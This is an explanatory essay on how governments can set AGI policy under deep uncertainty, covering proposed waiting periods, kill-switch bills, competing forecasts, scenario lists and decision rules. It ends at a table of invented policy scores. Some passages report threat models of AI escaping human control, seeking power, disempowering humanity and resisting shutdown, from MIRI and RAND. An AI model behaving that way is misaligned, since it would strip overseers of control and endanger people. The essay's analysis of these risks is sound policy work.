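# Making policy under deep uncertainty about the outcomes of AGI

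## What deep uncertainty about AGI is, and the stances policy can take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. Nobody knows whether or when they will succeed, and experts disagree about whether anyone can make such systems safe and about who would gain from them. Governments have to legislate, spend and negotiate in the meantime. Planners call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. Over the past two decades or so, they have developed ways to choose policies under it, mostly for problems such as flood defence, water supply and sustainable development.

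### A waiting period for new models

The US Congress faces a decision of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. It includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the wait would give researchers more time to test for safety and improve security.

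Whether Congress should adopt the wait depends on how AI develops. If a model in the next few generations would escape human control, two or three months of testing might catch the fault, and the delay would be a small loss by comparison. But if no test of that length could find the fault, Congress would have done better to pass the permanent ban on "superintelligence" that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose. If the systems stay controllable and the main danger is that a rival state gets them first, a wait that binds only American companies gives away part of their lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson had that danger in mind when he said, in Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, that "we have to maintain our edge over China". Amodei shares the worry and pairs the wait with tighter controls on chip exports. If AI changes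 society slowly, over decades, the wait guards against little and adds a compliance cost that big firms can bear more easily than small ones. And if the next models would bring large benefits soon, the wait postpones those benefits.

The merits of the government's other options also depend on how AI develops. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that an order President Trump signed in June suggests that companies give the federal government 30 days to review new models before release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills, including the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. Trump called the claim that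 AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The kill switch will seem pointless to anyone sure that he is right and inadequate to anyone sure that AI will destroy the world.

### AGI and alignment

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences can matter in law. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, defined it broadly to a Senate subcommittee as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a stricter definition, under which a single system must be able to perform all economically valuable tasks. They add that this threshold gets harder to reach as automation advances, because people move to tasks that machines do not yet do, which changes the list of valuable tasks. The Sanders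 and Casar proposal, as quoted by WLRN, defines "artificial superintelligence" to include systems that only match human cognitive performance. Such systems are AGI on most definitions, so a ban in those words would cover AGI too.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes a misaligned system as one that operates "in ways that are inconsistent with the intentions of its human designers or operators". Even a perfectly aligned system would help a user who wants to build a weapon, and alignment does not determine who collects the profits. Solving alignment would therefore remove one large part of the uncertainty about AGI, but much would remain.

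### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, the part of the unknown that people can calculate, and uncertainty, the part they can't. An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses against fire faces risk, because past fires give a usable rate. If it had to cover the world against the first AGI, it would face uncertainty, because it would have no such record. Later writers drew the line differently. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel report in *Deep Uncertainty* that the analyst Edward Quade counted uncertainties as calculable even if their probabilities were subjective, meaning that a person assigned them from judgement. He still thought these were "among the least of our worries" compared with uncertainties about the state of the world and what people will do.

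The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
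3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. Each member of a legislature could be confident in a precise probability that AGI will end in disaster, but the legislature as a whole would still face deep uncertainty if those probabilities ranged from nearly zero to nearly one and no evidence could bring them together.

AGI meets all three conditions. On models, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sequence in which researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations slowly change their habits to use them. Each stage limits how fast the process can go. In a rival model, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note on a workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF),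 reports that growth models with this feedback loop can produce either bounded or explosive progress, depending on how strong the feedback is and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Good estimates of a model's parameters do not make up for choosing the wrong model.

Participants at the same workshop noted that parts of the technology industry now regard 8 to 10 years as a conservative estimate for the arrival of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor question what such forecasts measure. They cite one in which forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. It defines parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is very little evidence of whether AI will replace professional workers.

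People disagree about values even where they agree on the facts. The IMF workshop compared a future in which the use of AI spreads slowly and unevenly with one in which it spreads fast. The fast one has higher growth, but also heavier job losses and more economic power in the hands of a few large AI firms. Two finance ministers could accept both descriptions and still disagree about which future they would prefer for their country.

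Walker and colleagues divide uncertainty into five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. Levels 4 and 5 count as deep uncertainty.

| Level | What the planner knows | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future is clear enough; small checks on the assumptions will do | Whether companies will still be training large models next year |
| 2 | The possible futures and their probabilities | How far the price of using a given model will fall, judging by past prices |
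| 3 | The possible futures and their order of likelihood, without numbers | Whether offices will adopt AI sooner than hospitals |
| 4 | A list of plausible futures that nobody can rank, or that the parties rank differently | Whether AGI would stay under human control |
| 5 | Only that something important is unknown | Outcomes that nobody has yet described |

Papers number the levels of uncertainty differently, so a "level 4" problem in one can be a "level 5" problem in another. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, uses four levels, and at the highest we know only that we do not know.

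The scale does show that uncertainty about AGI varies in depth. Ordinary forecasting can handle some of it, so a government that calls the whole subject unknowable throws away information it has. Writers also disagree about whether the deep part will shrink. Walker thinks that uncertainties of this sort are unknowable now but will diminish as events unfold. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that nobody should expect time or new information to resolve them. Nordström writes mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, in public services, but the classification that the paper borrows from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests how both could be partly right. More facts can reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, but they usually do not reduce uncertainty about one's own values, and they may not reveal what is possible. By that reasoning,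 a few more years of watching AI could well settle how fast businesses adopt it but leave people as divided as before over how much inequality it is fair to accept for the sake of growth.

### Policies that rest on one expected outcome

Much of the public argument about AGI comes from people who think they know, at least roughly, how it will go. A single-outcome stance builds policy on one expected outcome, and three such stances are prominent.

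Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect disaster if anyone builds AI well beyond human level. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, analyses MIRI's own statement of the problem. In MIRI's account, an AI that surpasses people will pursue goals that do not match human well-being. It will seek control and resources because they help with almost any goal, and it will disempower or kill humanity, either on purpose or as a side effect. MIRI concludes that governments should together halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and should build an "off switch" in advance. The forecast is conditional on such an AI being built and does not depend on AGI arriving soon. The worry about China can be answered on the same grounds, because whoever builds the systems first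 gains nothing if the systems end up holding the power. If the premise is right, the policy follows quite naturally and even a 90-day wait seems irrelevant, so nearly all the dispute is about the premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI progress to be slow and ordinary. They count electricity and the internet as ordinary, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. Their evidence is largely historical. Productivity gains from electric motors took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is also slow in safety-critical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed roughly 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They recommend policies that make society more resilient to harm, and oppose drastic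 interventions that assume a superintelligence nobody can control.

AI research has moved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and Amodei now says that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". That alone does not refute their argument, which is about how fast organisations put AI to use and which they say would hold however fast the methods improved. Rapid change in how whole industries work would count against it. They are also the least pure example of a single-outcome stance. They call the future they describe the median outcome, admit that they cannot be certain of it, and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Even their case against drastic intervention compares outcomes, since they argue that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Some of their recommendations would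 still apply if they were wrong about the pace.

The investor Marc Andreessen expects success and wants to hasten it. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, which Oldenburg and Papyshev take as the founding text of this view, holds that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. It argues that markets are better than any central authority at discovering what works, and that their gains eventually reach people whom the inventors never meet. On this view, regulation mainly slows growth and lets rival countries gain ground. The manifesto's main strength is that it counts the losses from delay, which cautious proposals often leave out. It offers much less guidance on what to do if a particular technology fails in a way that cannot be reversed.

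Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe researchers who decline to argue about AGI and concentrate on harm that AI does now, such as surveillance, bias and the exploitation of workers. This is more a view about priorities than a forecast, but it includes the option of refusing a harmful system even when it works, which the other camps tend to leave out.

A single-outcome stance is reasonable when the evidence for one outcome is overwhelming, because effort spent on the others is then wasted. But Lempert and colleagues argue that in long-range planning generally, a policy tuned carefully to a best guess may fail when the future surprises planners, as it regularly does. They give the example of the Cold War, whose sudden and peaceful end few had foreseen. They would have planners ask which actions today are consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.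 The same objection applies to a single-outcome stance on AGI.

### The case-by-case stance

The case-by-case stance holds that policy should assess how good or bad each plausible outcome would be, including its benefits, without assuming which one will occur. A government could follow only part of this stance. For instance, it could keep an open mind about which outcome will occur and prepare for every conceivable AI catastrophe, but never consider the value of faster medical research. It could also weigh harms and benefits carefully, but only in the one future it expects.

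RAND's work on AGI is a clear statement of the claim about knowledge. Mitre and the RAND engineer Joel Predd published a paper in February 2025 on the problems AGI would pose for US national security, and Mitre took five of them to the Senate that March:

- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive capability, such as a first cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back.
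- Systemic shifts. It might alter the balance of power more gradually, as militaries and economies adopt it. Historically, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.
- Empowered nonexperts. It might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, though knowing how to build one is not the same as building it.
- Artificial entities. It might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme case resist attempts to turn it off.
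- Instability. The race to build it might itself bring on a conflict, even if the technology falls short, because governments act on what they believe their rivals can do.

In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that any sensible strategy has to account for all five problems and "not over-optimize for any one". He gave two examples of measures that ease one problem but aggravate another. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense for a country that wants to be first, but it might provoke China into racing and so add to instability. A moratorium until developers can prove they have control deals with the danger of a rogue system, but it may let China or another country pull ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

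The warning covers only part of the case-by-case stance. The five items are problems rather than outcomes, and several could occur together. They are also all dangers, so a strategy that scored well on all five could still forgo most of AGI's potential benefits. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd also treat AGI as a technically credible possibility, while explicitly leaving open when, how, and whether it will arrive.

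The IMF has taken a similar line for economic policy. Its deputy managing director, Bo Li, spoke on April 15, 2026 at a panel on the widening gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag (IMF, *AI and the Resilience Gap*, 2026). According to News Ghana, Li said governments should not "lock your policy into one view" of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread, and should avoid both chasing the hype and missing risks that look remote now. The workshop note by Barhoumi and colleagues, from the same month, states that there is no single "baseline" AI future that policymakers can assume.

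The IMF goes further than RAND on value, because it considers productivity gains alongside job losses and financial instability. It is narrower on knowledge than Li's words suggest, because both of the workshop's scenarios assume that AI will be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They differ only in how fast the economy adopts it, and one is called the baseline. Neither includes a loss of human control or a stall in research. The scenarios are reasonable for studying taxes and banks, but a finance ministry that planned for both would still be relying on one view of the technology.

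The case-by-case stance differs from moderation, which is a preference for policies in the middle of the range. A policy in the middle can rest on quite definite beliefs. Amodei's waiting period lies between a ban and no restriction, but the reasons for it, as Common Dreams quotes them, are that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that building it safely is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. Someone who judged case by case might support the same wait, but might equally support a drastic measure if one outcome were bad enough and the measure did little harm in the others. A compromise can also do badly in every outcome. For example, a delay might be too short to find a dangerous fault but long enough to lose a lead.

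People who take this stance can still hold firm opinions about policy. When RAND asked Mitre for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said, "To be honest, I don't know." But he still gave firm advice, including that military cyber operators should be experimenting with the best models now. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and reject both winning the race and slowing it as the aim of US strategy. Mitre urged the government, in testimony to the Senate, to prepare one plan for a loss of control and another for China getting ahead. The first plan would be unnecessary if AI were certain to remain a controllable tool, and the second would be of little use if AGI were certain to kill whoever builds it.

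## Listing the outcomes and judging how far forecasts can rank them

A government that wants to weigh each plausible outcome first needs a list of them. The list should be short enough to use but still separate outcomes that call for different policies. Outcomes differ mainly in how fast AI improves, how fast people and organisations adopt it, how hard it is to align, and who ends up with the power and the gains.

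### How fast AI improves and spreads

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for the speed of progress. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four courses that AI could take:

- Progress stalls. The best systems in 2030 are about as capable as those of late 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take a person hours, but they make things up and need a lot of supervision.
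- Progress slows. Systems do well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. People still set the tasks and check the important decisions.
- Progress continues. Systems complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. They still have trouble learning as they go and coping with complex real-world situations.
- Progress accelerates. Systems match or surpass people at mental work and pursue broad goals on their own. Robots mostly still lag behind people.

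Each of the four courses has two variants, which for the last course are AGI and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. They found that evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four courses. The experts they consulted agreed, and had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

These courses describe what AI can do, but not how much difference it makes outside the laboratory. A broader RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), traces much of the disagreement among experts to disputes over capability, diffusion and takeoff.

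The capability dispute is about whether today's methods will lead to AGI if companies keep adding computing power and data. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Doubters think current systems lack something that scaling will not provide, such as an internal model of how the world works. Some add that these systems could not invent the missing piece themselves.

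The diffusion dispute is about how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. AGI might spread quickly, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a very capable system might help organisations install it. But sign-ups are weak evidence that a hospital or a factory has reorganised its work, and regulation, liability and the need for physical equipment all slow such reorganisation. People's own impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

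The takeoff dispute is about what happens after AI matches people at key mental tasks. If AI does most AI research, the resulting feedback might produce years of progress in months or weeks. Some researchers expect this feedback to build gradually, with visible effects at every stage. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold it back for a decade or more. A fast takeoff could also happen inside a company while the outside economy looked much as before, so that outsiders noticed too late to respond. A list that sorted outcomes only by speed would miss that combination.

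### From combinations to a list

Suppose a planner takes the OECD's four courses and allows two settings for each of the other dimensions: adoption is slow or fast, alignment works or fails, and power is widely held or concentrated. That gives 32 combinations, which is too many to use.

Some combinations are incoherent, because an AI system outside human control and a small group of people cannot both hold the power. Others differ only in ways that no longer matter. How quickly offices adopted AGI, for example, makes little difference once it has escaped control. Still others call for the same policy, at least for now. A government would probably respond to stalled progress much as it would to slow progress, by making better use of the AI it has and dealing with the harms AI already causes.

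Two outcomes may call for the same policy from one planner and different policies from another. A finance ministry may need to distinguish fast adoption from slow adoption but have little use for distinguishing two ways alignment could fail. A security agency might need the opposite. Neither should drop a combination merely because it seems unlikely. A planner who keeps doing that ends up with one expected outcome, as in the single-outcome stances.

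Here is one list that a national government could end up with:

| Outcome | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI, and AI improves little | Time to adapt | The benefits AGI would have brought |
| Capable AI short of AGI, adopted slowly | Workers and regulators can adjust | Most people wait a long time for the gains |
| Capable AI short of AGI, adopted fast | Rapid growth | Job losses, and more power for a few firms |
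| A disaster caused by AI short of AGI | None | Lives, and trust in the technology |
| Aligned AGI, widely shared | Most of what AGI could offer | Upheaval in work and institutions |
| Aligned AGI, controlled by a few | The technology works as its owners intend | Everyone else depends on those owners |
| AGI outside human control | Little or none | Human power, and possibly human survival |
| Something not on the list | Unknown | Unknown |

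### Judging each outcome on its merits

AGI can work as its engineers intended and still lead to a political failure, so dividing the outcomes into AGI that works and AGI that fails is too crude. For example, a few people might control an aligned AGI that does what they want. If they want to stay in power for good, alignment helps them do it, and more alignment research alone would not prevent that outcome.

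Such concentration is a realistic prospect. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports an international panel's finding that a few American and Chinese organisations dominate the development of the most advanced AI. Governments can therefore judge the same outcome differently. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* warns that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative marginalisation. The EU could regard an aligned AGI built in California as a serious loss even if the US government considered it a success.

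British officials have tried to keep such differences visible by rating an outcome on several scales. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs, developers racing one another neglect safety, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. On a chart with six scales, this future rates high for capability and poorly for security, international cooperation and the distribution of gains. A single overall score would not show that it combines substantial growth with severe risks.

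A future without AGI should also be judged on both its benefits and its harms. It avoids a loss of control and a new kind of tyranny, so people who worry about those outcomes tend to count it as safe. But Smith notes that AI is already shortening the time that research takes. If AGI would have brought a cure ten years sooner, the deaths that cure would have prevented are part of the harm of not having AGI. The size of that harm depends on what AGI could do for medicine, which nobody knows.

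### Which courses still fit the evidence

Of the OECD's four scenarios, the stall is now the hardest to defend. It assumes that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it was in late 2025, and AI has already advanced well past that point. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) tracks scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI solved 40% of them at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By October it had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

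Progress could still stall from 2027 onwards. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes, including technical limits, tighter credit, a public backlash and new regulation, and several of these have little to do with how good the technology is. The world would then have much stronger systems than in the OECD's version of a stall. A planner should therefore keep "AI improves little" on the list of outcomes but revise its description of capabilities.

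The slow course also looks doubtful, at least for work on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track in October. Hobbs and colleagues had described slow progress as reaching tasks of hours or days in 2030. Progress would now have to nearly stop for that to be right.

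The evidence fits continued rapid progress well. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months. Suppose the length it can complete 80% of the time is six hours at the end of 2026 and doubles at the same rate. It would then reach a working month, about 160 hours, in the autumn of 2029, after a little under five doublings. That is close to what the OECD's third course describes for 2030. The calculation covers only software, where progress is easiest to measure.

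AI progress could still accelerate. Todd writes that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. But Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AI still lacked continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Those gaps resemble the weaknesses that persist in the OECD's third course, so whether the third or the fourth course proves more accurate may depend on how soon researchers close them.

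Evidence about adoption is much harder to interpret. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other questions, had expected $90 billion by December. Yet Todd agrees that large effects on employment and national output have not appeared. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the forecasters of rapid technical progress were right and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Either slow diffusion or the early stage of a fast change would explain their absence.

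### What surveys of researchers can tell a planner

The best-known forecasts of AGI come from a series of surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Sarma and colleagues report that the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of labour, the corresponding date was 2116, down from 2164.

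The 69-year gap between the two answers is very odd, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every job. Some respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace their staff. Other effects of wording are smaller, but Sarma and colleagues still put them at 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a probability curve to the few points each person gives and then combine the curves, and that both steps call for judgement.

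Researchers answered a newer round of the survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved to 2042, and the date for automating all occupations moved to 2098. The survey team could not fully explain why the two dates remain so far apart. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

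One forecast from this round already looks far too late. Todd notes that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. The respondents' dates are also inconsistent, because they put this feat 12 years after machines would surpass people at everything. A planner can reasonably conclude that AI researchers as a group have predicted some capabilities too late, but it would be rash to subtract 28 years from all their other dates.

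### Which signals deserve weight

Besides surveys, forecasters use prediction markets, models that extrapolate from computing power, and trends in test results. Sarma and colleagues compared the signals that policymakers hear most about and rated how robust each is. Their ranking includes "scaling laws", which are observed patterns in how performance improves as developers add computing power and data.

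| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | More computing power does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier across methods | High | Definitions differ, and the forecasters may share a bias |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | They may break if methods change |
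| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread, and the disciplines disagree |

A "high" rating means that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it accurately predicts the date of AGI. Even that independence is questionable. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies move in the same circles and share incentives, so their errors may be correlated. The companies that invest most also tend to make the boldest claims, so their spending does not independently confirm those claims.

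Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts supports the view that the direction of forecasts is more trustworthy than their dates. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had been more optimistic than most and had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

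By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the loudest public predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and five is a tiny sample. Both records would make sense if most people expected too little and a few famous people promised too much too soon.

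Individual forecasters also give dates, and some keep changing them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, a higher bar, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Hassabis estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two or three years away. Hassabis also told an interviewer that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, prefers the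 December estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

Policymakers' expectations can change just as much. According to RAND Europe, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year". A budget that depends on either date would be fragile because the forecast could be wrong.

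Better forecasting methods may narrow some of these gaps. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest's questions are resolved within months, so forecasters quickly learn whether they were right. But policymakers usually need an estimate of how a given measure would change the odds. A legislator can do little with a 20% chance of disaster without also knowing the chance if the law passes. AI forecasters probably still do worse than the best people on such conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

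Forecasts can help rank the possible speeds of technical progress by likelihood, and they show the faster ones as more likely. They are much less help in predicting adoption, and almost no help in predicting whether alignment will work or who will hold the power.

### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

People still publish numbers for the worst outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%. A quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

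Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as feeling expressed in numbers. Forecasters also cannot build a track record on events that happen once or never. If one person says 1% and another says 0.01%, and nothing happens, the outcome is little evidence of who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government must give the people it restricts a reason they can examine, which an expert's hunch does not provide.

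Good evidence supports the factual part of this claim. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, although no forecast of catastrophe had been tested in between.

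The usual reply is that nobody can avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that people who make a decision are "implicitly forecasting what's likely to happen". Suppose that the proposed waiting period for new models causes a loss of one unit, that an escape from control would cause a loss of 100, and that the tests would catch half of all dangerous faults. The expected gain from the wait is then 50 times the probability of an escape, which exceeds the loss from waiting if that probability is above 2%. A legislator who accepts these figures and votes against the wait is acting as if the probability were below 2%.

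The reply is sound, but people sometimes overstate what it proves. It shows that a choice gives some outcomes more weight than others, but it doesn't make anyone's 10% estimate more accurate. The threshold also depends as much on values as on probabilities. If an escape would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, waiting is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all.

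Unreliable estimates still have a modest use when a choice depends on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. If every reasonable estimate lies on the same side, the exact figure doesn't affect the choice. If reasonable estimates lie on both sides, as they would with a threshold of 2%, a survey median can't settle the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

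### How a list can mislead

Some errors come from the list itself, most obviously when it omits an outcome. RAND's review largely assumes that investment and improvement will persist, and does not develop the possibility of a long stagnation. Forecasts that cover only AGI's arrival date can also distract from systems that become dangerous earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI well short of general intelligence might still cause serious harm through cyberattacks or biological research. Mitre warned the Senate that the race to AGI could bring on a war even if the technology fell short. Combining the four dimensions of progress, adoption, alignment and power does not automatically produce that outcome, so analysts have to add it themselves.

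A less obvious error comes from splitting one outcome into many. Yudkowsky described it in the notes to a prediction market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where traders bet on what the reason will be if things go well. An outcome counts as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future and people now alive do not die or suffer some other awful fate. Yudkowsky wrote 15 possible explanations. In one, world leaders delay AI long enough to solve alignment. In another, simply training a model to be kind works. Traders gave that one 17%, the highest price on the list.

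The prices are all conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely such an outcome is. Yet listing 15 routes to safety can make safety seem more likely. Yudkowsky warned that people give an outcome more total probability when someone divides it into subcategories and leaves the alternative whole. The list omits the many ways things could go badly and the reasons each hopeful story might fail. One option is a joke about this, in which reality is impressed by long lists of good outcomes, and traders priced it at 3%.

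The reverse error, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, is to underestimate an outcome's probability by breaking it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. If a forecaster divides an AI takeover into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, the product is about 11%. That figure is too low if some of the steps are unnecessary, or if the early ones make the later ones more likely. Sceptics of AI risk can make this error as easily as believers can make the opposite one.

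Even a planner who avoids probabilities can let the way outcomes are listed determine how much weight they get. Treating the OECD's four courses as equally important gives acceleration a quarter of the total weight. If the planner splits acceleration into AGI and superintelligence and weights all five outcomes equally, acceleration gets two fifths, although nothing about the world has changed.

Planners can guard against this by dividing good and bad outcomes in equal detail and by keeping an entry for whatever they have not thought of. Yudkowsky's market had such an entry, for something wonderful that no other option described, and traders gave it 8%. Planners can also merge two entries, or split one, and see whether the preferred policy changes. If it does, the choice depends on how they happened to divide the outcomes.

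## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

Most policies do well in some outcomes and badly in others, so a planner needs a decision rule as well as a list of outcomes. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing a policy based on how each one scores in each outcome. The most familiar rule weights the scores by probability. Others use no probabilities, which makes them attractive when experts cannot agree on the odds of disaster, but they have defects of their own.

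### Four rules and one example

Suppose a government has cut its list to three outcomes. In one, progress is slow and AGI does not arrive. In the other two, progress is fast and AGI does arrive, and alignment proves either easy or hard. The government is considering three policies. Accelerate subsidises AI development and removes obstacles to it. Prepare lets development continue but pays for testing, security and emergency plans. Halt stops companies from training more powerful systems. Officials score each policy in each outcome from 0 to 100. These scores are invented:

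| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, easy alignment | Fast progress, hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 65 | 85 | 45 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 60 |

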